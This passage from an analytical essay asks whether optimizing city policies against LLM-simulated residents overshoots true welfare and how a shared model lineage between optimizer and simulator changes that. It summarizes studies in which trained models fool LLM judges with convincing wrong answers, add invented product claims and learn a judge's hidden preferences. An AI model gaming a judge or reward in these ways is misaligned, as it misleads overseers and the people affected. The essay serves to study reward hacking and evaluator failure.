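| Populism in elections | 53.0% | 26.7 → 29.9 | 54.9% | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 57.5% | 1.7 → 4.8 | 52.4% | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 57.5% | 1.6 → 1.9 | 52.4% | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Most of the harms increased, but from low levels. The largest relative rise, 189% for Qwen's disinformation on social media, amounts to about 32 more posts in 1,024. The rise in Qwen's misrepresentation amounts to about four more sales pitches. Llama's disinformation on social media fell, even though its posts became more popular. The abstract can mislead because it sometimes combines results from different models. For example, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

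The results also depended on how the simulated audience was described. The results in the table came from an audience with short biographies. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by details such as age, education and income. With the biographies, harm increased in 18 of 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm. With the demographic profiles, it increased in only 13 of 20, even though the models' average gains with the audience were larger in five of six comparisons. Populism and misrepresentation still rose every time, but unsafe encouragement usually fell. More success with an audience therefore didn't always come with more harm.

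These changes followed very weak selection. Choosing the better of two messages is best-of-n with n = 2, which the usual formula puts at about 0.19 nats of KL divergence from the untrained model, though training on the winners may have moved the models further. If the audience always ranked messages consistently, a model that reproduced the winning messages perfectly would beat its untrained version about two-thirds of the time. The highest win rate in the table is 57.5%.

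In the exploit model described earlier, harm comes from rare, very bad candidates, and a search through two candidates would almost never find one. El and Zou's results look more like a small shift in how often common features appear. If the audience slightly prefers pitches with specific claims, even weak selection makes such claims more frequent, including false ones. In one example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of. After training with text feedback, the model described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which wasn't in the product description.

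Qwen and Llama come from different model families than GPT-4o mini, but El and Zou also trained GPT-4o mini against an audience played by the same model. With the biographical audience and rejection fine-tuning, it won 58.1% of the sales contests and 51.7% of the social media contests. OpenAI's system blocked training on campaign speeches. El and Zou reported no harm rates for this model, so the experiment does not show whether an optimizer does more harm when it shares a model with its audience.

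### Whether the harms amount to lost welfare

The harm measures are narrower than their names suggest. The disinformation test counts any number or quantitative claim missing from the source text, so it would count a correct figure from another source as well as an invented death toll. The populism test counts phrases such as "fight for the people", which some voters might consider a fair description of their candidate. A rise in either measure shows that the messages changed in a way many people would dislike, but it doesn't show that anyone became worse off.

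El and Zou checked the tests by labelling 100 messages by hand. The test results usually matched the human labels, though the test for unsafe encouragement missed four of ten cases. GPT-4o ran the tests and belongs to the same model family as the simulated audience, so the two could miss the same things. If both missed a certain kind of misleading claim, training could make such claims more common without raising the measured harm.

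Estimating welfare from these measures would require knowing what people did because of the messages and how it affected them. Suppose 1,000 people buy the watch case after reading that it is silicone. If 900 don't care about the material and 100 lose $5 of value each because it is something else, the false claim costs buyers $500 in total. A false claim that sold a single unsafe charger could do more harm, but a count of false claims would treat the two cases alike.

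The gains do not measure welfare either. In training, both messages describe the same product, candidate or event, so a customer gets the same watch case whichever pitch wins. A better pitch can help if it gives people accurate information they need, but the win rate doesn't distinguish this from empty persuasion. When the win rate rises along with false claims, true welfare could plausibly fall from the start, but the experiment doesn't measure welfare.

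Real audiences might also react differently, because, as El and Zou point out, people can use outside knowledge to recognize and punish fabricated claims. The trained messages would then gain less approval from real people than from simulated ones. If real people didn't react this way, the messages would win real approval but still mislead some of them. For the city, the main risk is in how the optimizer describes a rule. If simulated residents prefer specific promises, the search will favour descriptions that contain them, including promises the city cannot keep.

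### Policies that reached real people

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a tax planner and a set of artificial workers, none of them language models. The workers gathered materials, traded and built houses for income in a simple game, and both they and the planner adapted during training. In simulation, the planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the alternatives, including a Saez schedule.

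The researchers then recruited people online to play a simplified version of the game. With human players, the AI-designed taxes achieved about the same trade-off between equality and productivity as the Saez schedule, a strong alternative, so their lead on that measure had nearly disappeared. Some of the lead may have disappeared because the game was simplified, not because the artificial workers were unrealistic. The AI-designed taxes did better than the Saez schedule on a measure of social welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

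In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had real people vote on a policy optimized against simulated ones. People played an investment game in groups of four, with unequal starting wealth. Each player decided how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund, which grew and was paid out according to a redistribution rule. The researchers trained virtual players to imitate how people had played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the virtual players' votes. This rule reduced the initial inequality and gave little to players who contributed little. When new groups of people tried it alongside rules designed by humans, a majority voted for it.

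This is good evidence that a search against simulated people can find a policy that real people prefer. But the conditions were favourable. The virtual players had learned from people in the same game, so nearly all the training data were relevant. The rule could only divide a fund, which left few ways to exploit an error in the simulation, and real people tested the rule soon after it was chosen. A city's data on past benefits would be much less relevant to a new rule, and the effects could take years to appear. The votes also measured approval, so the experiment doesn't show whether a popular rule is good for people in ways they don't notice.

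Both projects used reinforcement learning over many simulated games, a much longer search than the 23 or so revisions in *LLM Economist*. That makes their success more impressive, but we can't use it to set a safe number of candidates or a KL budget for the city, because the optimizers started without a language model's prior knowledge and learned within a small game. A language model can write almost any rule from the start.

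### Curves and end points

To find a turning point, researchers would have to measure real outcomes for policies from several stages of a search, which none of these studies did.

| Study | Search strength | Optimizer and simulated people | Role of real people | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karten and colleagues | About 23 revisions | Same Llama model | None in testing | Simulated end point |
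| Ji and colleagues | 50 iterations | Genetic algorithm; GPT-3.5 | Compared single answers | Simulated curve and end point |
| *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* | Generations of 201 for one harm, until no improvement | Genetic algorithm; o3-mini as writer and judge | Rated stories and measures | Simulated end points |
| Huang and colleagues | Repeated bandit updates | Small neural networks; Qwen2.5-3B | Supplied past posts and behaviour | Simulated end point |
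| El and Zou | Better of two, one training pass | Qwen or Llama; GPT-4o mini | None as audience | Approval and harm before and after |
| Zheng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Separately trained planner and workers | Played under the chosen taxes | Human end point |
| Koster and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Trained rule; imitations of human players | Played and voted | Human end point |

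The score that Ji and colleagues plot over the course of the search is the one they were optimizing. El and Zou come closest to recording both a proxy and something people care about. They report a strong positive correlation between success and harm in eight of ten cases, but each case has only three points, one for the untrained model and one for each training method. The training methods also differ in kind as well as strength. Letting the audience choose among 2, 4, 8 and 16 messages would give the first few points of a curve.

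Even when the policy found at the end of a search improves welfare, a shorter search might have found a better one. In the invented example at the start, a city that tested only the rule found with 10,000 candidates would see that its residents were better off than before, but could easily miss that a search through 100 would have helped them more. The human tests by Zheng and colleagues and by Koster and colleagues don't rule out this possibility either.

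## How a shared model lineage could move the turning point

A shared lineage could bring the turning point forward, push it back or leave it where it was. No experiment has settled which, so the case for each rests on argument and calculation. The city's numbers are again invented. A "related" optimizer here is one that runs on the same base model as the simulated residents.

An optimizer from the same model lineage as the simulator might propose more of the rules that the simulator overrates. It might also fail to reject them when it checks its own work, and in reinforcement learning it might learn the simulator's errors more readily. Or the simulator might score everything the optimizer writes higher, which would not change the choice of rule.

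With only ordinary errors, as in the Gaussian model, true welfare has no turning point, so a shared lineage can only change how steeply it rises. If the errors on a related optimizer's rules had a variance of 2 instead of 1, true welfare at 100 candidates would be 1.45 instead of 1.77, but it would still rise as more candidates were searched. A turning point requires something like the rare exploits described earlier, so the effect of lineage on it depends largely on whether lineage changes how many of those exploits the search finds.

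### More exploits among the proposals

The earlier exploit, a clause that cancels a benefit after one late form, scores well because simulated residents always file on time. An optimizer running on the same model as the residents may also predict that people always file on time, which would give it no reason to avoid such a clause, while an optimizer running on an unrelated model may have learned from other data that people miss deadlines.

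Suppose 1 in 500 of the unrelated optimizer's rules is an exploit, but 1 in 125 of the related optimizer's. Everything else stays the same, including the exploit's simulated score of 8 and true welfare of −2.

| Candidates (n) | True welfare, 1 exploit in 500 | True welfare, 1 exploit in 125 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| 13 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 1.26 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1.09 | −0.31 |

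The peak moves from about 40 candidates to about 13, and its height falls from 1.26 to 0.86. True welfare drops below its starting level at around 77 candidates, compared with about 350 for the unrelated optimizer.

If a city found the best search strength with an unrelated optimizer, then switched to a related one and kept comparing 40 candidates, it would get a true welfare of 0.56, less than half of what it expected. The city would have trouble spotting the problem from the average quality of the proposals, since the two optimizers differ by only 0.012 in true welfare before any search. Reading the proposals would help more, provided the readers can recognize an exploit. At the related optimizer's higher exploit rate, a random sample of 200 rules would contain at least one exploit 80% of the time, up from 33%.

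The fourfold increase is an assumption. A shared blind spot makes some increase plausible, but the size of the increase depends on how often the blind spot affects the rules the optimizer writes. For example, a model may misjudge deadlines but rarely propose strict ones, because most of the benefit rules in its training text are lenient.

### A second opinion that repeats the error

The city could also use the optimizer to check each rule for problems before the simulated residents see it, or to check only the winning rule. This helps if the optimizer catches problems the simulator misses, which is less likely if both make the same errors.

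The simplest way to use a second judgement is to average it with the simulator's score. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the error variance of an average of J scores, each with error variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between their errors:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

For two scores this is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. The city could instead use the optimizer's score as a veto and discard any rule it rates below average. Suppose a bad rule has a true welfare of −1 but scores 2 because the simulator overrates it by 3. If the two sets of errors are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, the optimizer's error on this rule has mean 3ρ and variance 1 − ρ². The rule passes if that error exceeds 1.

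| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | True welfare at 100 candidates, using the average | Chance that the bad rule passes the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.05 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.90 | 72% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.80 | over 99% |

The simulator's score alone gives 1.77, so a second judgement with a correlation of 0.9 adds almost nothing to the average. Using it as a veto may make things worse. The veto still discards half of all rules, since half are rated below average, but it lets through nearly every rule of this bad kind, so such rules become almost twice as common among those the simulator scores.

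Real correlations are probably less extreme. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from the same base model, and 0.24 on average between different models. These figures are for judges of AI answers, not policies, but they give an idea of how large the effect might be. A related checker would be worse but still quite useful. In the example, the bad rule would pass about 39% of the time at a correlation of 0.24 and about 55% at 0.375.

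Even if the city measures the correlation accurately, it won't know from that whether both judgements miss the same exploit. Afrin and Shihab cite a result showing that, in groups of voting models, correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the models fail on the same item. Two judgements could disagree about most rules and both miss the late-form clause, or agree about most rules and differ on that clause.

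Shared failures probably arise because a checker tends to mark a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this tendency, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports that checkers accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own. Policies have no answer key, but an optimizer that predicts everyone will file on time would presumably make a similar mistake by approving a strict deadline.

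A model that sometimes writes bad rules may still recognize them when checking. It may write a harsh clause by chance and object to it on a second reading, so the city should test whether its optimizer can spot known bad rules.

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

In reinforcement learning, the simulator's scores also shape what the optimizer writes next. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal end point of training is

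q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(s(x)/β)

As before, p and q are the probabilities before and after training, and s is the simulated score. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this standard result as a baseline for how models learn to exploit a faulty checker. Ideal training does not change the relative odds of two outputs with the same score. An optimizer that starts out four times as likely to write an exploit as an honest rule with the same simulated score will therefore still be four times as likely to do so after training.

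Actual training usually takes small steps and may have little or no KL penalty. Such training favours outputs that are already probable, so a four-to-one lead for the exploit would tend to grow. Training could enlarge the difference even if lineage affected only the first batch of proposals.

Li and colleagues also studied what happens when one model learns many tasks at once. They trained a tiny model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same planted answer but kept the number of checker errors the same.

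At the start, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. This share fell to 2.5% when the checker accepted each planted answer on only one problem. When the checker accepted the same planted answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16%, though the ten runs varied widely. With training steps three times as large, the share rose by 60 percentage points on average and increased in every run. The pattern disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model.

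This happens because training on every problem adjusts the same weights. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on others, and each problem where the checker rejects that answer makes it less likely again. The effect depends on whether the model tends to give the wrong answer on the problems where the checker accepts it. Removing errors from the checker therefore helped more when the model repeated those errors everywhere. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors produced true accuracies 8 points apart with the smaller training steps and 38 points apart with the larger ones.

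Suppose the city trains one optimizer to write rules for benefits, parking and housing. If the simulated residents overlook deadlines only in parking rules, training on the other two topics will discourage harsh deadlines, but if they overlook deadlines everywhere, training on all three will encourage harsh ones. A shared base model makes it more likely that the simulator fails to penalize a mistake the optimizer repeats across topics. This is an extrapolation, since the checker in the experiment was a program with planted errors and had no model lineage. A city that trains its optimizer only on benefit rules also has no other topics to discourage a bad clause.

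Within a single topic, a high score for one rule can also make other rules more likely to be proposed. In the simplified model that Shang and colleagues analyze, an output gains probability partly from high-scoring outputs that the optimizer represents similarly. Suppose the simulated residents overrate both app-only applications and automatic penalties because their model associates both with efficiency. An optimizer from the same lineage may group the two in the same way, so a high score for one would also make it propose the other more often. An unrelated optimizer might have to learn each error separately. No result in that paper tests this conjecture, and a related optimizer could equally spread a correct lesson faster.

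### Favouritism that leaves the choice unchanged

A simulator may also add the same bonus, f, to the score of every rule a related optimizer proposes. The gap then widens by f at every search strength, including n = 1, where there has been no search. Because all candidates share the bonus, their ranking stays the same. The bonus also does not affect the ideal form of reinforcement learning, since multiplying every weight exp(s/β) by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged.

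Afrin and Shihab separate the two effects. Let b be the average offset that all candidates for one task share, and let v bound the spread of the remaining errors. For the best of K candidates, they prove that

average excess of the winner's score over its true quality ≤ b + √(2v log K)

average shortfall from the truly best candidate ≤ 2√(2v log K)

The offset appears in the first bound but not in the second, so it doesn't affect the choice.

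The city would lose this protection if it pooled rules from different optimizers. Suppose it collects 50 rules from a related optimizer and 50 from an unrelated one, all following the Gaussian model with the same average quality. If the simulator adds one point to the related optimizer's rules, one of them will score highest about 87% of the time instead of 50%. Even an unlimited bonus would only reduce the search to the 50 related rules, lowering the winner's average true welfare from 1.77 to 1.59. The loss would be larger if the unrelated optimizer wrote better rules. The bonus causes a different problem if the city stops at the first rule that scores above 3, because it makes the search end sooner.

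The city can't tell from average favouritism whether the simulator adds a small bonus to every rule or greatly overrates a few. In the exploit model, the simulator overrates each exploit by 10 points, so raising the exploit rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 125 raises the average error by only 0.06. A bonus of 0.06 on every rule would raise the average by the same amount but leave the turning point at 40 candidates, while the extra exploits would move it to 13. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated favouritism towards a judge's own model family after controlling for quality, and found it for GPT and Claude judges but not for Llama or Mistral. An estimate like this shows whether a judge's scores are too high on average, but the city would also need to know which rules receive the extra points.

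### Prose and schedules

A simulator that reads rules as prose may respond to style as well as content. Two models with the same training may favour the same phrases and ways of organizing an argument. Some drafts will match the simulator's preferences better than others, so the favouritism will vary from rule to rule, and the search will select the drafts that match better.

Suppose that wording accounts for half of the simulator's error variance. If the optimizer submits ten wordings of a single benefit schedule, the highest-scoring wording will score about 1.1 points above the average, although residents would receive the same benefit under all ten. Converting each proposal to a fixed list of numbers, the earlier safeguard against manipulation, also removes this source of error. In the Gaussian model, halving the error variance this way raises true welfare at 100 candidates from 1.77 to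 2.05.

The conversion has to remove the wording itself, because hiding the optimizer's name would probably achieve little. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that concealing who wrote an answer barely reduced judges' preference for their own answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored selections that contained no stylistic cues, and their preference for their own selections was no longer significant after controls. Style may not be the only cause of self-preference in prose, though. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that familiar wording did not fully explain the bias, which was stronger when judges recognized their own output.

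Simulated residents still need to understand a numerical schedule. The city can write one plain template and fill in each candidate's payment, taper and deadlines. If the optimizer writes the explanations instead, the candidates will again differ in style.

Writing the policy as a numerical schedule removes only the effect of shared style. The late-form clause would become a line such as "missed forms allowed: 0", but simulated residents who always file on time would still overrate it, and an optimizer from the same model lineage could still propose it too often.

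### When a related optimizer turns later

There is also a good argument that shared lineage delays the turning point. A language model tends to propose the kinds of rules that are common in its training data. A simulator built on the same model was trained on the same data, so it may predict reactions to those rules more accurately. An unrelated optimizer might propose unfamiliar schemes, such as a benefit tied to a foreign tax system, for which the simulator's predictions are inaccurate. The search could then find exploits simply because the schemes are unfamiliar to the simulator.

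If familiarity reduced the exploit rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000, the peak would move from 40 candidates to about 130, and its height would rise from 1.26 to 1.60. Halving the variance of ordinary errors while keeping the exploit rate at 1 in 500 would raise the peak to about 1.5 but move it only to about 43 candidates. The related optimizer would then do better mainly because each search finds better rules, since the number of candidates the city can safely search would change little.

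Theory gives some support to the idea that a scorer has to suit its optimizer. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves, for a simplified learner, that one reward model can raise true reward faster from some starting points while another does so from others, so no reward model is the best teacher for every optimizer. The theorem concerns the speed of improvement and doesn't establish that a reward model suits an optimizer better when they share a lineage.

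Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that PPO gave significantly worse results when the reward model and the model being trained had different starting models. They measured benchmark scores, not a turning point, but their result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that unrelated scorers are safer.

Familiarity is an imperfect defence, because a model can be familiar with a kind of rule and still be consistently wrong about it. The city's model was probably trained on thousands of descriptions of benefit forms, mostly written by officials and rarely by people who gave up halfway through one. More text of this kind would reduce the simulator's random errors, but the simulator would still overestimate how well people cope with paperwork.

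Which effect is larger depends on why the simulator overrates the exploits. Suppose an unrelated optimizer writes 10 exploits in every 5,000 rules. The simulator overrates 8 of them because they are unfamiliar and 2 because of a blind spot about paperwork. If a related optimizer writes a quarter as many unfamiliar exploits but four times as many that use the blind spot, it writes 2 of the first kind and 8 of the second. The total is still 10, so the turning point does not move. If the unrelated optimizer's exploits divide 5 and 5, the same changes give the related optimizer about 21, or 1 in every 235 rules, and the turning point comes sooner. If they divide 9 and 1, the related optimizer writes about 6, or 1 in every 800 rules, and the turning point comes later.

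The city could look for this difference by sorting the bad rules it finds, though it would need people or outcome data to identify them. Unusual designs that the simulator misread favour a related optimizer, while ordinary designs with a common misjudgement favour an unrelated one.

### What "sooner" means

How the city measures search strength also affects whether a related optimizer reaches its turning point sooner. Suppose the related optimizer writes exploits at a rate of 1 in 125 and receives one point of constant favouritism.

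| Measured at the turning point | Unrelated optimizer | Related optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates compared | 40 | 13 |
| KL from the optimizer's own start (nats) | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Simulated welfare | 3.44 | 3.92 |
| True welfare | 1.26 | 0.86 |

The related optimizer reaches its turning point after fewer candidates and at a lower KL than the unrelated one, but at a higher simulated welfare. Without the favouritism, its simulated welfare at the turning point would be 2.92, and it would turn sooner by all three measures. The order by simulated welfare reverses once the favouritism bonus exceeds about 0.52. A city that stops at a simulated score of 3.44 would then stop the related optimizer before its peak, even though a limit of 40 candidates would take it well past that peak.

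KL is also hard to compare across optimizers, because each one's KL is measured from a different starting distribution. Suppose one optimizer has already been trained so that each of its proposals is as good as the best of ten from the original model. Choosing the best of 4 from this optimizer is then the same as choosing the best of 40 from the original. The trained optimizer reaches its turning point at 4 candidates and 0.6 nats from its own start, while the original reaches it at 40 candidates and 2.7 nats. Simulated and true welfare are the same for both at that point. The trained optimizer looks more prone to overoptimization only because its earlier search isn't counted.

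Measuring both from a common starting point would fix that comparison but could hide a difference that matters. Two optimizers that differ only in their exploit rates, 1 in 125 and 1 in 500, have a KL divergence between them of only about 0.005 nats, yet that is enough to move the peak from 40 candidates to 13.

Reinforcement learning raises the same problem with training steps. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against a judge with 7 billion, all from the Qwen2.5 family. He recorded when the judge accepted a given share of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. With a threshold of 50%, the larger model reached it at about step 90 and the smaller at an estimated step 192. With a threshold of 30%, the steps were about 45 and 49, and KL showed no clear difference either. The larger model was therefore about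 twice as fast or about equally fast, depending on the threshold. Wang did not measure a turning point, because accuracy on new problems barely rose before the judge was fooled.

True welfare can reach a higher peak even when the turning point comes sooner. Suppose the related optimizer still writes exploits at a rate of 1 in 125, but its ordinary rules are better by 0.5 on average, perhaps because its base model has more information about local benefits. True welfare would then peak at 1.32 after about 12 candidates, compared with a peak of 1.26 for the unrelated optimizer. A city would do better with the related optimizer if it could keep its searches short, but with the unrelated one if it insisted on comparing 100 candidates.

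## Experiments on policies and judges from the same model family

No experiment appears to have trained the same optimizer against both a related and an unrelated simulator and compared the turning points. The closest experiments use school mathematics or factual questions, with an answer key in place of true welfare and a language-model judge in place of the simulated residents. The model being trained, which machine-learning papers call the policy, has the optimizer's role. It is called the *student* here to avoid confusion with benefit rules.

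### Twelve pairings of student and judge

In the experiment closest to the city's question, Wang trained the two small Qwen2.5 models mentioned earlier (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) as students against eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo-2 families. Wang tested 12 of the possible student-judge pairings. In each, the judge was given a problem and the student's solution, but not the correct answer, and asked whether the solution was right. The judge's confidence in "yes" was the reward. Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the student wrote eight solutions to each problem and learned to favour those that scored above the group's average.

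Wang measured how far a student had fooled its judge with the formula

fooled share = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts before training, and F is the share it accepts now. A judge that goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to 60% has a fooled share of 50%, because it now accepts half of the wrong answers it used to reject. The table gives the results for the smaller student, which solved 33% of new problems before training. Discrimination is the probability that a judge, before training, scores a right answer above a wrong one.

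| Judge | Discrimination | Step when fooled share reached 30% | Fooled share, steps 101–150 | Student's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 98% | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 13 | 99% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 19 | 83% | 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 17 | 85% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 23 | 67% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 17 | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 49 | 37% | 33% |

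Among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the student had the least success against the one from its own family. That judge also made fewer mistakes at the start, accepting 16% of the student's wrong answers, compared with 28% for the Llama judge and 27% for the OLMo judge. These results give no sign that a student makes more of the errors a judge overlooks when the two come from the same family.

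However, the largest Qwen judge was also the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. It is fairer to compare judges that were about equally good at this, and in those comparisons the Qwen judges fall in the middle. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was fooled sooner and more badly than the large Llama judge, but was about as hard to fool as the large OLMo judge. The smallest Qwen judge did worse than the small Llama judge and slightly better than the small OLMo one. The judge's family seems to matter, but judges from the policy's own family were not consistently easier to fool. Each pairing had only two to four runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

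Wang mainly asked whether a judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the student. If the lead matters more, a judge far more capable than its student should take longer to fool. Two comparisons that he chose in advance contradicted this prediction. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller student than the 7-billion-parameter one had over the bigger student, yet the smaller student reached a fooled share of 50% after about 26 steps and the bigger one after about 90. Across all 12 pairings, better discrimination was associated with a lower final fooled share (a rank correlation of −0.69). With so few pairings, Wang could not separate the two explanations statistically.

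The students learned to write convincing wrong answers. One solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted set out every step correctly, then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points at any check. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval in a control run, the larger student gained 5.4 points, which suggests that the judge's reward had limited its improvement. The smaller student showed no clear gain even in the control.

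Every student was a Qwen model, so the experiment cannot separate a family effect from the judge's ability. That would take students from a second family. Write h(Q,L) for the fooled share when a Qwen student trains against a Llama judge, and so on for the other pairings. The effect of lineage is then

lineage effect = [h(Q,Q) − h(Q,L)] − [h(L,Q) − h(L,L)]

If a judge is easy for every student to fool, both brackets shift by the same amount and the shift cancels. For the large judges in the table, the first bracket is 37 − 67, or −30 points. Suppose a Llama student reached 20% against the Qwen judge and 70% against the Llama judge. The second bracket would be −50 points and the lineage effect would be +20. That would mean students fool judges from their own family more, even though the table suggests the opposite. If the Llama student instead reached 40% and 60%, the lineage effect would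 be −10.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports on experiments that trained several language models against several public reward models. The reward model that produced the highest true reward depended on the starting language model, as the paper's theorem had predicted. The experiments did not isolate the effect of using a policy and a reward model from the same family.

Wang also gave a separate 3-billion-parameter Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers learned against the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled it, with fooled shares of 5% and −18% for the two students. A negative share means that Llama accepted these answers less often than ordinary wrong ones. For answers learned against the two larger Qwen judges, the share ranged from 7% to 36%. Some of what the students learned was therefore specific to the judge that trained them, but without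 a second Qwen judge for comparison, it is unclear whether the whole family shared the weakness.

### A preference passed on through scores

A student can also pick up a judge's preference about something the scored texts never mention. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) asked small Llama and Qwen models to write lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47. The judge was the student's own base model, either instructed to love a particular animal or fine-tuned to prefer it. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and the student was trained on those scores with GRPO. The student never saw the judge's instructions, and the rules for the lists excluded the animals' names.

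Training changes a student in many ways that have nothing to do with animals. To isolate the effect of the judge's preference, Kim and Choi trained a second copy of each student from the same starting point, with a judge that preferred a different animal. They compared the probabilities each student assigned to the two animals' names in sentences about its favourite animal, and measured how much the log of their ratio changed during training. The transfer, S, is half the difference between the two students' changes.

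The experiment covered 48 combinations, made from two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two combinations failed a check because the student broke the rules for its lists too often. In 17 of the other 46, the student moved toward its judge's preference, at a false-discovery rate of 5%, so about one in twenty of these findings should be false. Six of the 17 involved only numbers.

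The effects were small. A transfer of 0.035 means the relative probability of the two names differs between the two students by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. Across the 17 combinations, this factor ranged from about 1.02 to 1.18. Kim and Choi also let students from 12 combinations answer questions freely. The students' choice of animals shifted in only two combinations, and the evidence for those shifts was weak after correction for the number of tests.

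Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, any of which can fail. In *emission*, the judge's preference affects its scores. A judge that loved elephants, for example, slightly favoured invented words that shared letters with "elephant", and judges of number lists favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. In *absorption*, the favoured lists happen to be ones that move the student's own preference in the same direction. For the first training step, the effect is roughly

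change in preference ≈ learning rate × sum of d(c) × k(c) over the lists c

Here d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores for list c, and k(c) is how much more probable that list becomes as the student's preference shifts towards the first judge's animal. If the judge gives higher scores to lists with positive k, training on those scores shifts the student towards that animal. If the higher-scoring lists have positive and negative k in equal measure, the products cancel and the preference does not change.

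In the third stage, *transfer*, these small pushes accumulate over 80 training steps, although the student's lists change along the way and the pushes can change direction. In the fourth, *behaviour*, the shift reaches the student's answers. The shift often did not get this far. In one combination, the transfer was fairly large but did not affect the form of the name the student used in its answers, so its choices stayed the same.

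In two of the combinations, Kim and Choi removed the cause of the transfer by giving both students the average of the two judges' scores. This left out only the part on which the judges disagreed, which made up a few per cent of the variation in the reward. The students changed as much as before overall, but the transfer disappeared.

Changing the judge's model gave the clearest result on lineage. When a Llama student had a Qwen judge, or the reverse, the judge's preference still affected its scores in 45 of 46 combinations, but no combination met the criterion for transfer. The unrelated judge favoured different lists, which had little to do with the student's own preference. Judges with 8 billion parameters also produced no detectable transfer in 16 tests, even when they came from the student's own family. Transfer therefore depended on the judge and student sharing a base model, and belonging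 to the same family was not enough. Some transfer may have gone undetected, but overall the effects were clearly stronger with the student's own model than with the other family's.

For the city, this is evidence that an optimizer may learn some of a simulator's preferences more readily when both use the same base model. If the simulated residents had a slight, irrelevant preference for flat payments, their scores on thousands of parking rules might nudge a related optimizer towards flat payments when it later writes benefit rules. But the experiment used planted preferences, very small models and a judge that scored texts by their probability. Marks out of 100 from simulated residents are a coarser signal, but that may not protect the city, because replacing the judge's scores with simple rankings made no detectable difference in the two combinations where Kim and Choi tried it.

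The direction of the shift is also hard to predict. In another test, the judges preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers but again scored only meaningless lists. At the end of training, six of twelve combinations showed transfer, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. A related optimizer could likewise move away from what its simulator favours.

### Errors that cross family lines

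A policy and judge are most closely related when they are the same model. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models answer mathematics problems, judge their own answers and train on the ones they accepted. The models had to answer without showing their reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. The share of its own answers that the 4-billion-parameter model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

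If these errors fooled only the model that made them, a judge from another family would have caught them. Zhou gave the student's wrong answers from before and after training to four other judges. The last column applies the above formula for the fooled share to Zhou's figures.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Fooled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student itself (Qwen3, 4B) | 65% | 91% | 73% |
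| Qwen3, 8B | 59% | 83% | 60% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76% | 92% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48% | 57% | 17% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, so using a judge from another family did not remove the problem. How much family mattered depends on the measure. Acceptance rose by 20 to 26 percentage points among the Qwen judges, but by only 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. Gemma's rate could not rise as far, though, because it already accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers. As a share of the wrong answers each judge had rejected before training, Gemma's increase was larger than that of either of the larger Qwen judges. Llama had the smallest increase on both measures.

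Zhou trained the student against its own judgments, so the table shows how the resulting errors spread. It doesn't show how training would have gone with Llama as the judge, in which case the student might have learned to exploit Llama's weaknesses instead.

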